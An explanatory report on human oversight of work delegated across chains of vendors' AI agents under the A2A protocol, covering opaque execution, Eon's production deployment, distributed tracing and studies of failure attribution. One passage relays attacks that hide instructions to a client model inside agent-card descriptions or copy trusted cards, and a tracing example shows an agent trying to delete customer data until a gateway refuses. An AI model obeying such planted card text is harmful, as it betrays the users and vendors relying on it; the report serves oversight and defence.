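# Human oversight of work delegated across chains of opaque vendor agents

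## How work passes between vendors' agents, and what the protocol hides

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent send work to another over the web. An AI agent here means a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, calling other software as it goes. The two agents may come from different companies, run on different servers and use different models. The client agent asks for the work, and the remote agent does it. Each handover is a hop. A remote agent can also act as a client and pass part of its work to a third agent. Two or more hops in a row make a delegation chain.

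The originating user, whose request starts the chain, deals only with the first agent, called the user-facing agent. Companies she has never heard of may do the rest of the work. How much she can still find out, stop or correct depends on the records each company keeps and how much of them it passes back. A2A specifies some of this but leaves much more to the companies.

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. An agent often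 receives work over A2A and calls its tools over MCP, and its client sees only the A2A exchange.

### What crosses a hop

According to Ghumare, A2A standardizes four things: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines them, and a developer's published copy of it uses the names from version 1.0.

An agent card is a machine-readable JSON file that a remote agent's vendor publishes at a fixed address on its own web domain. It gives the agent's name, a description, its skills, the address to which clients send requests and how they must authenticate. A client agent reads the card before deciding whether to delegate. The vendor supplies all of the card's contents, and may omit the name of the organization behind the agent and the cryptographic signature that would let a reader check the card. No field lists the other agents that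 the remote agent relies on. Ghumare thinks the sample requests in a card's skills section are "closer to product copy than to documentation", which is a reason for caution in relying on the card.

A message is one turn of communication between the two sides, made of text, files or structured data. Each message has a role, "user" or "agent". These labels can mislead, because "user" means the client's side of that one hop. When a freight company's agent writes to a carrier's agent, the message has the role "user", although no person wrote it and the person who wanted the shipment is two companies away.

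A task is the record of one piece of delegated work. It has an identifier, a state, a message history and a place for outputs. The remote agent's server generates the identifier, and the client cannot supply one. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of the protocol's documentation, an agent may instead answer a simple request with a single message, which leaves no task to look up afterwards.

Under the specification, agents should return results as artifacts (outputs such as documents, tables or files), not as messages. Messages can be lost, because the remote agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history, and a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss status messages sent in between. The specification therefore bars both sides from relying on messages for critical information. If a remote agent warns halfway through a job that the ferry is full and it is looking at other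 routes, but sends the warning only as a status message, the warning may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

A task is always in one of nine states. A task that is "submitted" or "working" is with the remote agent. "Input required" and "authorization required" are interrupted states, in which the remote agent has paused to wait for more information or for permission. "Completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are terminal, and a client that sends another message to a task in one of these states gets an error. The ninth state, "unspecified", means the task's condition is unknown.

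The remote agent sets all of these states itself. "Completed" therefore means that the remote agent's software marked the job as successfully finished, and the protocol has no step for the client to confirm it. The client can ask for cancellation, but under the specification the attempt may fail. By default, the client's request stays open until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state, so the client may see no updates before then.

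### Opaque execution

Of the five guiding principles in the A2A specification, opaque execution concerns oversight most. Agents "collaborate based on declared capabilities and exchanged information", and they do so "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Version 0.2.1 already stated the goal that agents should work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools.

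The word "needing" means that the principle allows vendors to disclose more but does not require it. A vendor that wants to do so can use the optional metadata field in tasks, messages and artifacts, or offer a fuller agent card to clients that have logged in. It can also use extensions, which are additions to the core A2A protocol, each identified by a web address. An agent declares its extensions in its card, and a client asks for them in its request. The specification describes an imaginary citation extension that lets a research agent attach the title, authors and address of each source to its summary. Someone could write a similar extension that attaches the name of every subcontractor.

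However, the remote side decides which extensions to support. A remote agent's card can mark an extension as required, and its clients must then support it. A client can't impose an extension in the same way, because a remote agent that lacks the requested extension should ignore the request and carry on without it. A client that wants to know more than the remote agent offers can use a different agent, or its company can settle the matter by contract before any agent sends anything.

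One rule does forbid a server from revealing a task's existence to a client that lacks permission to see it. The rule is for access control, not for hiding how an agent thinks. The server should give the same "not found" answer whether the task is missing or off limits, as any sensible web service would. In a chain, however, the rule also hides a task two hops away from a company with a legitimate interest in it.

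### A freight order

In this fictional example, a user asks her assistant, agent A from vendor A, to ship a machine part from Turin to Oslo by Friday, for under 5,000 euros and not by air.

Agent A cannot book freight. It reads the card of agent B, a freight agent from vendor B, and sends B a message with the order. B's server opens task 17 and reports it as working. B compares routes and prices, then delegates the booking to agent C, which belongs to a carrier. C's server opens task 902 for its client B. C books a truck and a ferry for 4,100 euros, marks task 902 as completed and returns a booking confirmation as an artifact. B writes a shipping plan priced at 4,650 euros, returns it as the artifact of task 17 and marks that task as completed. A then tells the user that the part will arrive on Friday.

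All went well here, but B receives the words "not by air" only if A includes them in its message, and C receives them only if B does the same. If B had written to C, "Turin to Oslo, delivered by Friday, at most 4,200 euros," C could have sent the part by plane and still followed its instructions exactly. The user could have checked the date and the price, but she could not have told from the part itself how it had traveled, and the plan B sent back might not have mentioned it.

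Each A2A exchange is between a client and a remote agent, and the specification sets rules for those two. The table shows what each party in the freight order can see if every agent supplies only what the protocol requires.

| | User | Agent A (assistant) | Agent B (freight) | Agent C (carrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | Yes | Yes | Only what A puts in its message | Only what B puts in its message |
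| That B took part | Only if A tells her | Yes | Yes | Yes, as its client |
| That C took part | Only if B tells A and A tells her | Only if B tells it | Yes | Yes |
| Task 17 (A to B): state, messages, artifacts | What A chooses to show | Yes, apart from messages that B does not keep | Yes | No |
| Task 902 (B to C): state, messages, artifacts | No | No | Yes, apart from messages that C does not keep | Yes |
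| How B chose the carrier and set the price | No | No | Yes | No |
| How C planned the route | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who the user is | Yes | Yes | Only if A tells it | Only if B tells it |

Only vendor B can connect task 17 with task 902, because the standard fields of neither task refer to the other. Documentation from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, describes the same arrangement with two brokers, agents that take in tasks and send them on. The first broker gives its client one task number, receives a different one from the second broker, and keeps a private table matching the two. The client never sees the second broker's numbers. If vendor B loses, deletes or declines to share its table, the user's order can no longer be traced to the carrier's booking, even though A and C still have complete records of their own tasks.

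A also cannot get around B by asking C. Even if vendor A learned of C and of the number 902, C's server would still have to refuse the request, because its client is B, and it should answer as if no such task existed.

Task states omit detail in the same way. Task 17 can be marked "working" while B compares prices, while C waits for a ferry slot, or while B looks for a second carrier because C rejected the job. These situations look the same to agent A. If the user changes her mind, A can ask B to cancel task 17, but the specification's description of the cancel operation contains no rule about work that B has already passed on, so whether the truck still leaves Turin depends on how vendor B built its agent.

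### Reasons for opacity

A2A's GitHub page presents opacity as a way to improve security and protect intellectual property. In the freight order, vendor B's intellectual property would include its prompts, its pricing model and its list of reliable carriers. Its most obvious secret is its margin, the 550 euros between what it paid and what it charged. If A could read task 902, vendor A would see that margin and could book with the carrier directly next time. A freight agent that had to disclose everything might not join the network.

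IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists privacy as the first benefit. Agents can cooperate without exposing their internals, which may hold other customers' data. Under A2A's guidance for companies, developers should also avoid sending or requesting sensitive information that the work does not require. This is good practice, since the carrier, for example, does not need the user's name. But an agent that trims what it passes on may also remove a condition that matters. It might drop "not by air" as a minor detail if it does not know that the part contains a battery.

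Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the project's documentation, says that opacity fits the ordinary client-server model. A company can manage a remote agent with the logins, monitoring and access rules it already uses for other web applications. A remote agent that has no access to the client's memory or tools also has fewer ways to damage them.

The design also lets vendor B replace its model, rewrite its prompts or switch carriers without any client having to change its code, because clients depend only on the card and the exchanged objects. Companies that linked their web services in the 2000s kept their internal processes private partly to preserve the same freedom.

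### The objection

A vendor's freedom to change the hidden workings of its agent creates problems for everyone who depends on them. FutureAGI, which sells monitoring for AI agents and so has an interest in the matter, says a remote agent may do poor work by some internal measure without the client noticing, because the client can't see the score. It adds that descriptions of an agent's abilities can drift away from what the agent actually does, so a client may pick an agent that seems suitable from its description but fails on the real job.

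Debugging is harder for similar reasons. If task 17 fails, agent A receives a state, perhaps a message, and any details B attached. From these, vendor A must work out whether B misread the order, C made an error, or A's own message left something out. Checking the work is also harder, because a condition on how it is done, like the ban on air freight, may leave no trace in the result. A company that cannot show which agent went wrong will also have difficulty showing who should pay.

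The case for opacity in A2A is strong for a vendor's prompts and reasoning, which are of little use to the user, but rather weak for basic records of the work. After a late delivery, the user would want only the names of the companies that took part, the instructions each received, and the times at which each accepted and finished. The opacity principle covers thoughts, plans and tool implementations, but does not mention the identity of subcontractors. A cannot see the carrier, C, because the protocol works in pairs and has no standard field in which B would name it. Vendor B could therefore disclose C without giving up anything the principle protects. However, B may regard C as one of its tools, which would bring C back under the principle, and C's identity may itself be commercially valuable, as the example of the 550 euros showed. Even so, a name and a time reveal far less than a full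 record of an agent's reasoning, and a vendor could agree to disclose them only when something has gone wrong.

### How common these chains are

No figure seems to exist for the number of A2A chains that run between companies. The published figures are counts of supporting organizations, and an organization can support the standard, or even use it every day, without ever sending a task to another organization's agent. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced more than 150 supporting organizations, integration across the platforms of Google, Microsoft and AWS, and production deployments in several industries. Ghumare gave the same count of organizations that August.

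Vendors' documents do show that the software is ready for such chains. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) presents version 1.0 as a way for agents to communicate reliably across organizational boundaries, with support for both calling remote agents and offering agents to others. The Agentic AI Foundation describes agents that read each other's cards and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". FutureAGI writes only that one request in a company's system "might cross five A2A hops". Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, published by a company whose software manages traffic between services, mentions an online discussion that summer in which developers asked whether A2A solves a real operational problem or only adds another layer.

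The standard's promoters advertise its number of supporters. If orders like the freight example were already routine, they would probably advertise the number of orders instead. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that in late 2026 most A2A traffic still runs between agents under one company's control, where a manager who wants to see the whole chain can order the teams to open their logs. The freight order, which involves three vendors with no common management, would then be the harder and rarer case, and the one the protocol's designers were aiming at.

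### What the user would need to know

Suppose the machine part arrives on Monday, by plane. The user will first want to know who did what. A2A's guidance recommends that clients and servers take part in distributed tracing, which joins the records of each call under a shared identifier, but a trace across three vendors needs all three to contribute. She will also want to know whether her instructions were passed on intact and, if not, at which hop "not by air" was lost. She may ask why nobody consulted her when the ferry turned out to be full. The protocol provides a way to do so. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that when a remote agent pauses for authorization, the agent that called it may pause its own task too, until the request reaches a person. This works only if every agent on the way passes the pause along. Finally, she will want to know who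 is responsible for the delay and the broken condition, when her only agreement is with the vendor of an assistant that never handled the part.

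## Eon's use of A2A in production

Eon, a cloud data company, runs an assistant called Buzz that answers plain-language questions about a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an August 2026 post by Rachel Neriya Schifter for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how Buzz came to use A2A. The foundation hosts A2A and has an interest in its success, but much of the post is about what the protocol did not provide. The post is Eon's own account, and there seems to be no independent report on Buzz.

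Buzz began as a single agent with many tools. A one-sentence question could involve four of the company's systems, so Eon split the work among specialists. A root agent now picks a specialist, passes it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in one service, and the root agent reaches them with ordinary function calls. Eon runs the code on both sides of these calls, so it needs no protocol for them.

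### The agents that had to move out

Three kinds of agent could not stay in that service. The triage agent holds credentials for production systems, which Buzz should not have, and Eon releases it together with its backend software. The "Eon agent" answers questions from the semantic layer, a model of the customer's data that defines its tables, metrics and terms. Eon releases this agent whenever the data model changes, not on the assistant's schedule. Third, a customer's administrator may want to connect an agent that the customer's team built in a framework Eon does not run, with source code Eon will never see.

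Eon could have written a private interface for each of its own two agents, but it would have had to build and maintain login, retries, streaming and task tracking every time. It could not do this for a customer's agent, because neither side had written anything for the other. A2A gave both sides a published description of abilities, a login scheme they could both identify and a shared set of task states.

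The agent card turned out to be the most useful part of A2A. An administrator pastes in a web address and credentials, Buzz fetches the card, and Eon's software turns it into a tool that the root agent can call. The root agent can then send the next question to the new agent without any new code from Eon.

This also means that an agent's description of itself determines when it gets work, because the card's text goes into the root agent's model. Ghumare relays two attacks described by Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker hides instructions to the client's model in the card's descriptions or sample requests. A signature can show that nobody has altered a card, but someone still has to decide whether the organization behind it should get the work.

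Eon added two protections. One checks every address it receives, so that nobody can use Buzz to reach servers they shouldn't. The other is a switch that separates agents the root agent may choose by itself from agents it uses only when a user names them. This matters for oversight because a user who named an agent at least knows that it took part.

### Who is asking

Eon's customers define some terms differently by team and region. For example, a sales team might count anyone with a signed contract as an "active customer", while a support team counts anyone who logged in this month. Two employees could then type the same question and correctly get different numbers. If one agent passes the question to another without the employee's identity, the second agent answers as a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The reply looks normal, so the employee has no sign that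 the agent used the wrong definition for their team.

MuleSoft's *why every agent action must be traceable to a human identity* explains that an agent that calls another system with its own credentials loses the user's permissions and audit trail at the first hop. Companies often respond by giving the service account very broad access, and their logs then look the same whoever started the action. MuleSoft sells software for this problem, but developers who don't sell such software have run into it too. In the online discussion *Can I pass user_id from root agent to remote a2a agent?*, a developer wanted remote agents to look up stored memories about each user, which required knowing who the user was.

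Eon put the user's identity into the context identifier, a string that A2A uses to group related tasks and messages into one conversation. Eon's strings follow the Agent Development Kit format from Google, `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent splits the string to recover a real user and session. The Eon agent then reads the data catalog with that user's own access token, so the answer is limited to what the user's role allows.

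Schifter warns that Eon's client can create its own context identifiers because Eon owns both the client and the server. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client should not send its own context identifier unless it understands how the server will process the identifier. Eon meets that condition because it wrote the server. A server that cannot accept the client's identifier must reject the request with an error and must not generate a new identifier in its place.

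Other software reads the same field differently:

- LangChain's *A2A JSON-RPC* maps the context identifier to a conversation thread. Eon's string would become the name of a thread, and the user's name inside it would have no effect.
- Under MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker generates its own context identifier along with its own task number, so Eon's string would probably go no further than the first broker.
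- The software package *adk-server 0.8.3* makes up a user when it receives none, by putting "A2A_USER_" in front of the context identifier. Its records would then show a user who does not exist.

A plain string also doesn't prove identity, because any client with permission to call the server could write another person's name into it. A server that accepts calls from unknown clients would need something stronger, such as a signed record of the delegation.

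According to A2A's guidance for companies, messages carry no user identity, and the server identifies the caller from the login credentials sent with each web request. Those credentials may represent the end user, the client application or both. Agentic Portal's copy of the documentation keeps this rule. A client could therefore log in with a token issued to the user, if it can obtain one the server accepts. For a customer's agent, though, the administrator pastes in one set of credentials, so every employee's questions presumably arrive under the same login. Eon would like the specification to include a standard place to name the person asking. The existing authorization pause lets a remote agent ask for a permission but does not identify that person.

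### A number that a colleague can check

Eon says the biggest gap it found was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. Its example is the reply "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week," which a second person reading it cannot check.

The gap follows from how Eon divides work between MCP and A2A. An MCP tool returns rows of data, and the calling agent decides what they mean. When Buzz sends a question to the Eon agent over A2A, the Eon agent chooses the tables, joins and metric definition, then returns a conclusion without showing those choices.

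From the way the Eon agent builds an answer, one can work out what a colleague would need in order to check the figure:

- **The definition of "succeeded".** A task that failed once and worked on the second attempt might count or not.
- **The period.** "Last week" could mean the past seven days or Monday to Sunday, and the time zone moves tasks across the boundary.
- **The tables and joins.** A faulty join can duplicate rows and inflate the count.
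- **The asker's role.** A colleague with a different role could run a correct query and get a different number.
- **The time of the query.** Records that arrive late change the total.

The Eon agent plans and runs a database query for each question, so it has most of this information when it answers, but a text reply leaves it out.

Eon therefore wrote an A2A extension called DataContext. The remote agent still returns its answer as text, and the extension attaches a structured envelope of data context. Like any extension's data, the envelope travels as metadata, so a program can read it without interpreting the text.

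Each extension has a web address that identifies it, but Eon found that a developer who meets an unfamiliar address has nowhere to look up what it means. A client can therefore use only the envelopes that its developers have already written code for. Eon would like a registry of extensions to solve this.

The versioning rules create another way to lose the envelope. An incompatible change to an extension requires a new address, and a server must not fall back to an older version on its own. If Eon published a second, incompatible DataContext, a server that supported only the new one should ignore a client's request for the original and send the answer alone. The client would get no error, and its user would see an ordinary reply without provenance. Client software could guard against this by checking for the envelope and warning the user when it is missing.

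Whatever its exact fields, the envelope is the answering agent's own account of its work. It is much more useful to a colleague at the same company, who may be able to rerun the query, than to an outsider without access to the data.

### New ways to fail

"Adopting A2A added failure modes rather than removing them," Schifter writes. After the missing identity and provenance, Eon lists three more problems it found in production, and these were the first of the new failures to reach users.

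The specification shows why a hop can fail where a function call would not. If the connection drops after Buzz sends a question, Buzz cannot tell whether the remote agent received it. The specification allows agents to use a message's identifier to spot duplicates but does not require it. Repeating a question about last week's tasks only wastes time, but if agent B repeated a freight booking, a carrier's agent that did not check for duplicates could book two trucks.

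A client may also have to guess whether and when to retry after an error. A server should distinguish temporary failures from permanent ones and may suggest when to try again, but the protocol requires neither. Stopping work can also be impossible. LangChain's server, for example, does not currently support cancellation and answers a cancellation request with an error.

Eon still runs A2A version 0.3. Version 1.0 changed the message format, which according to Ghumare broke every parser written for the older one. The official toolkits include a compatibility mode, but their releases are staggered, and the JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification froze. A customer who built a new agent on version 1.0 would also have to support 0.3 for Buzz to communicate with it. DataContext should still work after Eon moves to 1.0, since the extension mechanism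 is the same in both versions.

Eon would still choose A2A. It can now rebuild the Eon agent without releasing a new version of Buzz, and a customer can connect an agent that Eon has never seen. Schifter says customers can do this but does not say how many have.

Eon could also offer DataContext to other companies. Under the process in *Extensions in A2A*, anyone may propose an extension by publishing its purpose, a draft and an explanation of why the core protocol is insufficient. One of A2A's maintainers must sponsor the proposal before it becomes an official experimental extension. Vendors that adopted DataContext would not have to invent their own formats, but each vendor could still decline to support it.

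### If the remote vendor were unwilling

Eon controls the code of its own two agents but cannot change a customer's agent. The customer can, and it has a reason to make its agent read the user's identity and return an envelope, because its own employees need correct answers. An unrelated vendor may have no such reason and may prefer not to reveal its sources.

In the freight order, suppose vendor A copied Eon's methods and vendor B rejected them. Agent A sends a context identifier containing the user's name. Agent B either refuses the request or accepts the identifier as a label for the conversation without parsing it. Agent A also requests an extension that reports the carrier and the means of transport. Agent B ignores the extension and returns only a date and a price. Both agents have followed the protocol, but the user knows no more than if vendor A had not used Eon's methods.

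Vendor A still controls its own software, which could tell the user that B returned no provenance, or decline to use B for orders with a condition like "not by air". With the switch Eon built, it could also send work to B only when a user asks for B by name. These measures alert the user to the missing provenance but don't supply it, and she may miss the cheapest shipment.

She might not want B to have her identity anyway. The Eon agent needs to know who is asking because the right answer depends on it, but a freight agent needs the route, deadline and conditions, and perhaps proof that a customer authorized the order.

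Even if vendor B were willing, it could not give her what Eon gives its customers. B might state in an envelope that the part went by truck and ferry, but she could not look at task 902 to confirm it. Eon's methods also cover only a single hop, so an envelope from the carrier would reach her only if B copied it into its own envelope and agent A showed it to her.

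## Tracing a request across companies and finding the agent at fault

Eon's envelope describes one answer from one agent. If the machine part in the freight order reaches Oslo by plane on Monday, vendor A has to reconstruct events at three companies. Engineers already use distributed tracing to do this for programs inside a single company, and A2A's guidance recommends the same method for agents.

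### Traces and spans

A trace consists of timed records called spans. Each span covers one operation, such as handling an order or calling another server. It contains the operation's name, start and end times, and outcome, along with the identifier shared by the whole trace, the span's own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. Software can use the parent identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree.

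For the tree to continue from one server to the next, each server has to pass the identifiers along. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defined a header called `traceparent` for this. A header is a short line that accompanies a web request, separate from its content. Aion, the issuer of an A2A extension for tracing, gives this example:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

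The four fields are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the caller's span and a set of flags. The flag 01 means that the caller selected this request for recording. Many systems record only a sample of requests to save storage, so a vendor can follow the standard and still have no spans for the order that went wrong.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies code for creating spans and sets rules for naming their contents, so that one tool can read records from programs by different makers. Each program sends its finished spans to a backend, a database with tools for searching and displaying them. The header carries only identifiers, so a company that has a trace identifier but cannot search the backend cannot look up the trace's spans.

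In the freight order, agent A creates the trace identifier when the user makes her request, and sends it to B with the identifier of its own calling span. B opens a span with A's span as its parent. Before B calls C, it writes the identifier of its own calling span into the header. If all three vendors record everything, they produce these spans:

| Span | Parent | Vendor | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
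| a1 | none | A | Handles the user's order | 10:00:00–10:06:40 |
| a2 | a1 | A | Sends the order to B (task 17) | 10:00:04–10:06:35 |
| b1 | a2 | B | Works on task 17 | 10:00:05–10:06:34 |
| b2 | b1 | B | Compares routes and prices | 10:00:10–10:02:50 |
| b3 | b1 | B | Sends the booking to C (task 902) | 10:03:00–10:06:20 |
| c1 | b3 | C | Works on task 902 | 10:03:01–10:06:19 |
| c2 | c1 | C | Reserves space on a cargo flight | 10:05:40–10:06:10 |

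A trace can hold far more detail when one organization controls every server on the path. *Observability in Agentic Networking* is a proposal for Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many servers. In one of its examples, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, and a gateway that checks calls to tools refuses the request. The trace links the agent's call to its model, its call to the tool, and the refusal. It also has a separate span for each permission rule the gateway tried, so an engineer can see which rule blocked the deletion.

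### What A2A asks of vendors

Under A2A's guidance for companies, clients and servers should trace requests, pass on the W3C headers, and keep detailed logs that include the task identifier and trace context. They should also keep audit trails of events such as the creation of a task or a sensitive action. In standards documents, "should" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, so a vendor that records no spans can still follow the protocol.

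Aion's extension has more exact rules for vendors that adopt it. A server that receives a valid `traceparent` header forwards the trace context to the servers it calls. If the header is missing or invalid, the server starts a new trace. If the connection cannot carry headers, the client puts the same fields in the request's metadata.

Under Aion's rules, servers should not return the trace context in their responses and should match up their records "in shared logging/tracing backends". Three unrelated vendors have no shared backend unless they agree to set one up. Aion also lets a server that faces untrusted callers ignore, clean or replace the incoming context. This is sensible because a stranger could otherwise put misleading entries into the server's logs. But this rule will most often apply at a vendor's boundary with other companies, so vendor B could break the trace there and still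 comply with the extension.

A second W3C header, `baggage`, carries labels the caller chooses. The Kubernetes proposal would use it for identifiers of the user who delegated authority and the agent doing the work. That might have given Eon a more standard place for the user's identity than the context identifier. But servers normally forward baggage to every server they call, so the carrier could receive the user's identifier without needing it. The proposal allows that identifier to be disguised, and Aion bars direct personal information from baggage.

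### The freight order, traced three ways

Suppose the three vendors share a backend. Vendor A searches for its trace identifier and finds all seven spans. It learns that B delegated the booking to C at 10:03 and that C reserved space on a cargo flight. It may still not learn why C chose a flight, because spans contain only what each vendor's programmers chose to record. Unless span b3 includes the text of B's message, A cannot see whether "not by air" was in it.

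The full text of prompts is bulky and often confidential, so the Kubernetes proposal suggests referring to them by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If B had stored the hash of its message in the shared backend, B could produce the message later and A could check that the text matched. The vendors would also have to agree on who runs the backend, because that company could see which carriers B uses and how often.

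Suppose B forwards the header, but neither B nor C shares its spans. Vendor A has spans a1 and a2, which show that it sent the order at 10:00:04 and that B's reply was complete by 10:06:35. Neither span identifies C. The trace identifier is still useful because all three companies hold records under the same 32 characters. A can ask B for everything recorded under that identifier. If A learns the carrier's name from the shipping label, it can ask C too, although C has no obligation to answer.

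A forwarded trace identifier lets A and C match their records without B's private table, which they would need to match the two task numbers. If A and C compared records, they would also notice a gap, because the parent of span c1 is b3, which neither of them has.

If B drops the header, C starts a new trace and records its spans under a new identifier. A search of C's records for A's identifier returns nothing, even if C is willing to help. B is again the only company that can connect the order to the booking.

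Vendor A cannot tell from its own records whether B forwards the header or drops it, because B returns no trace context in either case. A will normally find out only after something has gone wrong, but it could find out earlier by sending B a test order and asking for all the resulting spans, including those of any subcontractor.

### Who holds the records

When each vendor has its own backend, each decides how long to keep its spans. A2A's guidance for companies sets no retention period and does not require vendors to show their logs to anyone. If C deletes its spans after two weeks, and the user discovers a month later that cold in the cargo hold had cracked a seal, C no longer has the spans for that request.

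B gains by releasing its records if they show that C ignored a clear instruction, and by withholding them if they show that B left out "not by air". A refusal is therefore weak evidence against B, because even an innocent B has reason to keep its carrier's name and its margin private. Vendor A could rely more on a contract with audit rights or a legal duty of disclosure than it would on B's goodwill.

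Logs are also less useful when they do not identify the agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use. If ten agents share a key, a log that records only the key cannot show which of them made the call. The paper's introduction quotes these figures from another publication without giving the sponsor or the number of organizations. The figures also don't measure how many companies can see the traffic between their own agents and other companies' agents, which is harder to determine.

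Xiong, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, conclude in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) that using opaque agents in production will require richer monitoring and audit trails than the protocol alone guarantees.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes a method for use when logs are missing. It embeds a signal in text as the text is generated, so that an investigator can tell from the text alone which agent contributed to it. For the freight order, B and C would both have to adopt the method in advance, and a booking confirmation of a few lines may be too short to carry much of a signal.

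### Finding the fault in a complete log

Even if vendor A obtains every span and message, someone still has to read them and decide where the job went wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the record from two problems that remain when the record is complete. The decisive step may be hard to identify, or there may be no single decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

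Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how hard it is to identify the decisive step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together on one job. Each failure is labeled with the agent responsible and the step at which it made its mistake. The jobs were questions from two test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, that require steps such as browsing websites and reading files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and people designed the other, a team of five agents called Magentic-One, by hand.

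The labels depend on an exact definition of a decisive mistake. In a failed run, an agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if the run would have succeeded had someone corrected that step and the later steps adjusted to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours applying the definition. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

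The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the agent at fault and the step where the mistake occurred. In the "all-at-once" method, the model read the whole log and gave one answer. In the "step-by-step" method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. In a third method, the model chose the half of the log that contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

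The study's best-known figures are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step at fault, but averaging the published results shows that they come from different methods. The all-at-once method reached 53.5% on the agent but only about 9% on the step, below the 12% or so expected from random guessing. The step-by-step method reached 14.2% on the step and about 32% on the agent. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all the methods were close to zero on the step.

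The models were better at finding patterns across runs than at judging single runs. For Magentic-One, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though the methods were often wrong about individual runs. A company that reviews hundreds of failed orders could therefore learn which remote agent to stop using, even if it could not tell which agent spoiled the user's shipment.

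In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures in multi-agent systems into 14 kinds in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. They developed this taxonomy by closely analysing 150 traces, then used a language model to apply it to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building such systems. Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, any of which could have led to the machine part being sent by air.

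The three categories overlap heavily. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports design problems in 58.1% of the dataset's 1,642 traces, misalignment between agents in 53.3%, checking problems in 55.2%, and at least one failure of any kind in 75.3%. A trace with any failure therefore has failures in about 2.2 of the three categories on average, which makes it hard to attribute a breakdown to one mistake.

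People agree fairly well on which of these kinds of failure occurred. *Aegis* (2025) cites agreement scores for the taxonomy of 0.88 between human annotators and 0.77 between the language model and the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Later work on a different set of logs suggests that agreement on where a failure happened is lower.

### Scores since 2025

That later work, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presents TraceElephant, a test with 220 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One. When annotators first labeled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a similar scale.

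Chen and colleagues objected that Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs, such as its instructions and the messages it had received. They judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the fault from outputs alone. TraceElephant also records the inputs and includes the running software, so an investigator can go back to a suspected step, change it and see whether the outcome changes.

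Other researchers have trained models for this task. *ASCon* (2026) has the highest scores in the table below, but on a test other than Who&When that covers coding, mathematics and agent tasks. *StepFinder* (2026) reports its gains on Who&When relative to older methods, including an improvement of more than 200% over step-by-step on the Magentic-One logs. If step-by-step scored the 7% to 9% that Zhang and colleagues measured there, StepFinder would score above 20%.

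| Source | Test | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, complete log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, complete log and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *ASCon* | Its own main test | 81.58% | 63.90% |

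The rows are not strictly comparable, because the TraceElephant figures are for a model that was given the right answer to the original question, while the Who&When figures average runs with and without it. Without the right answer, accuracy on the complete TraceElephant logs falls to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step. The user in the freight order knows what she asked for, so the higher figures are closer to her situation. The models that Chen and colleagues found relatively strong, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

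In every row, the agent at fault is easier to identify than the faulty step. This is partly true by definition. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

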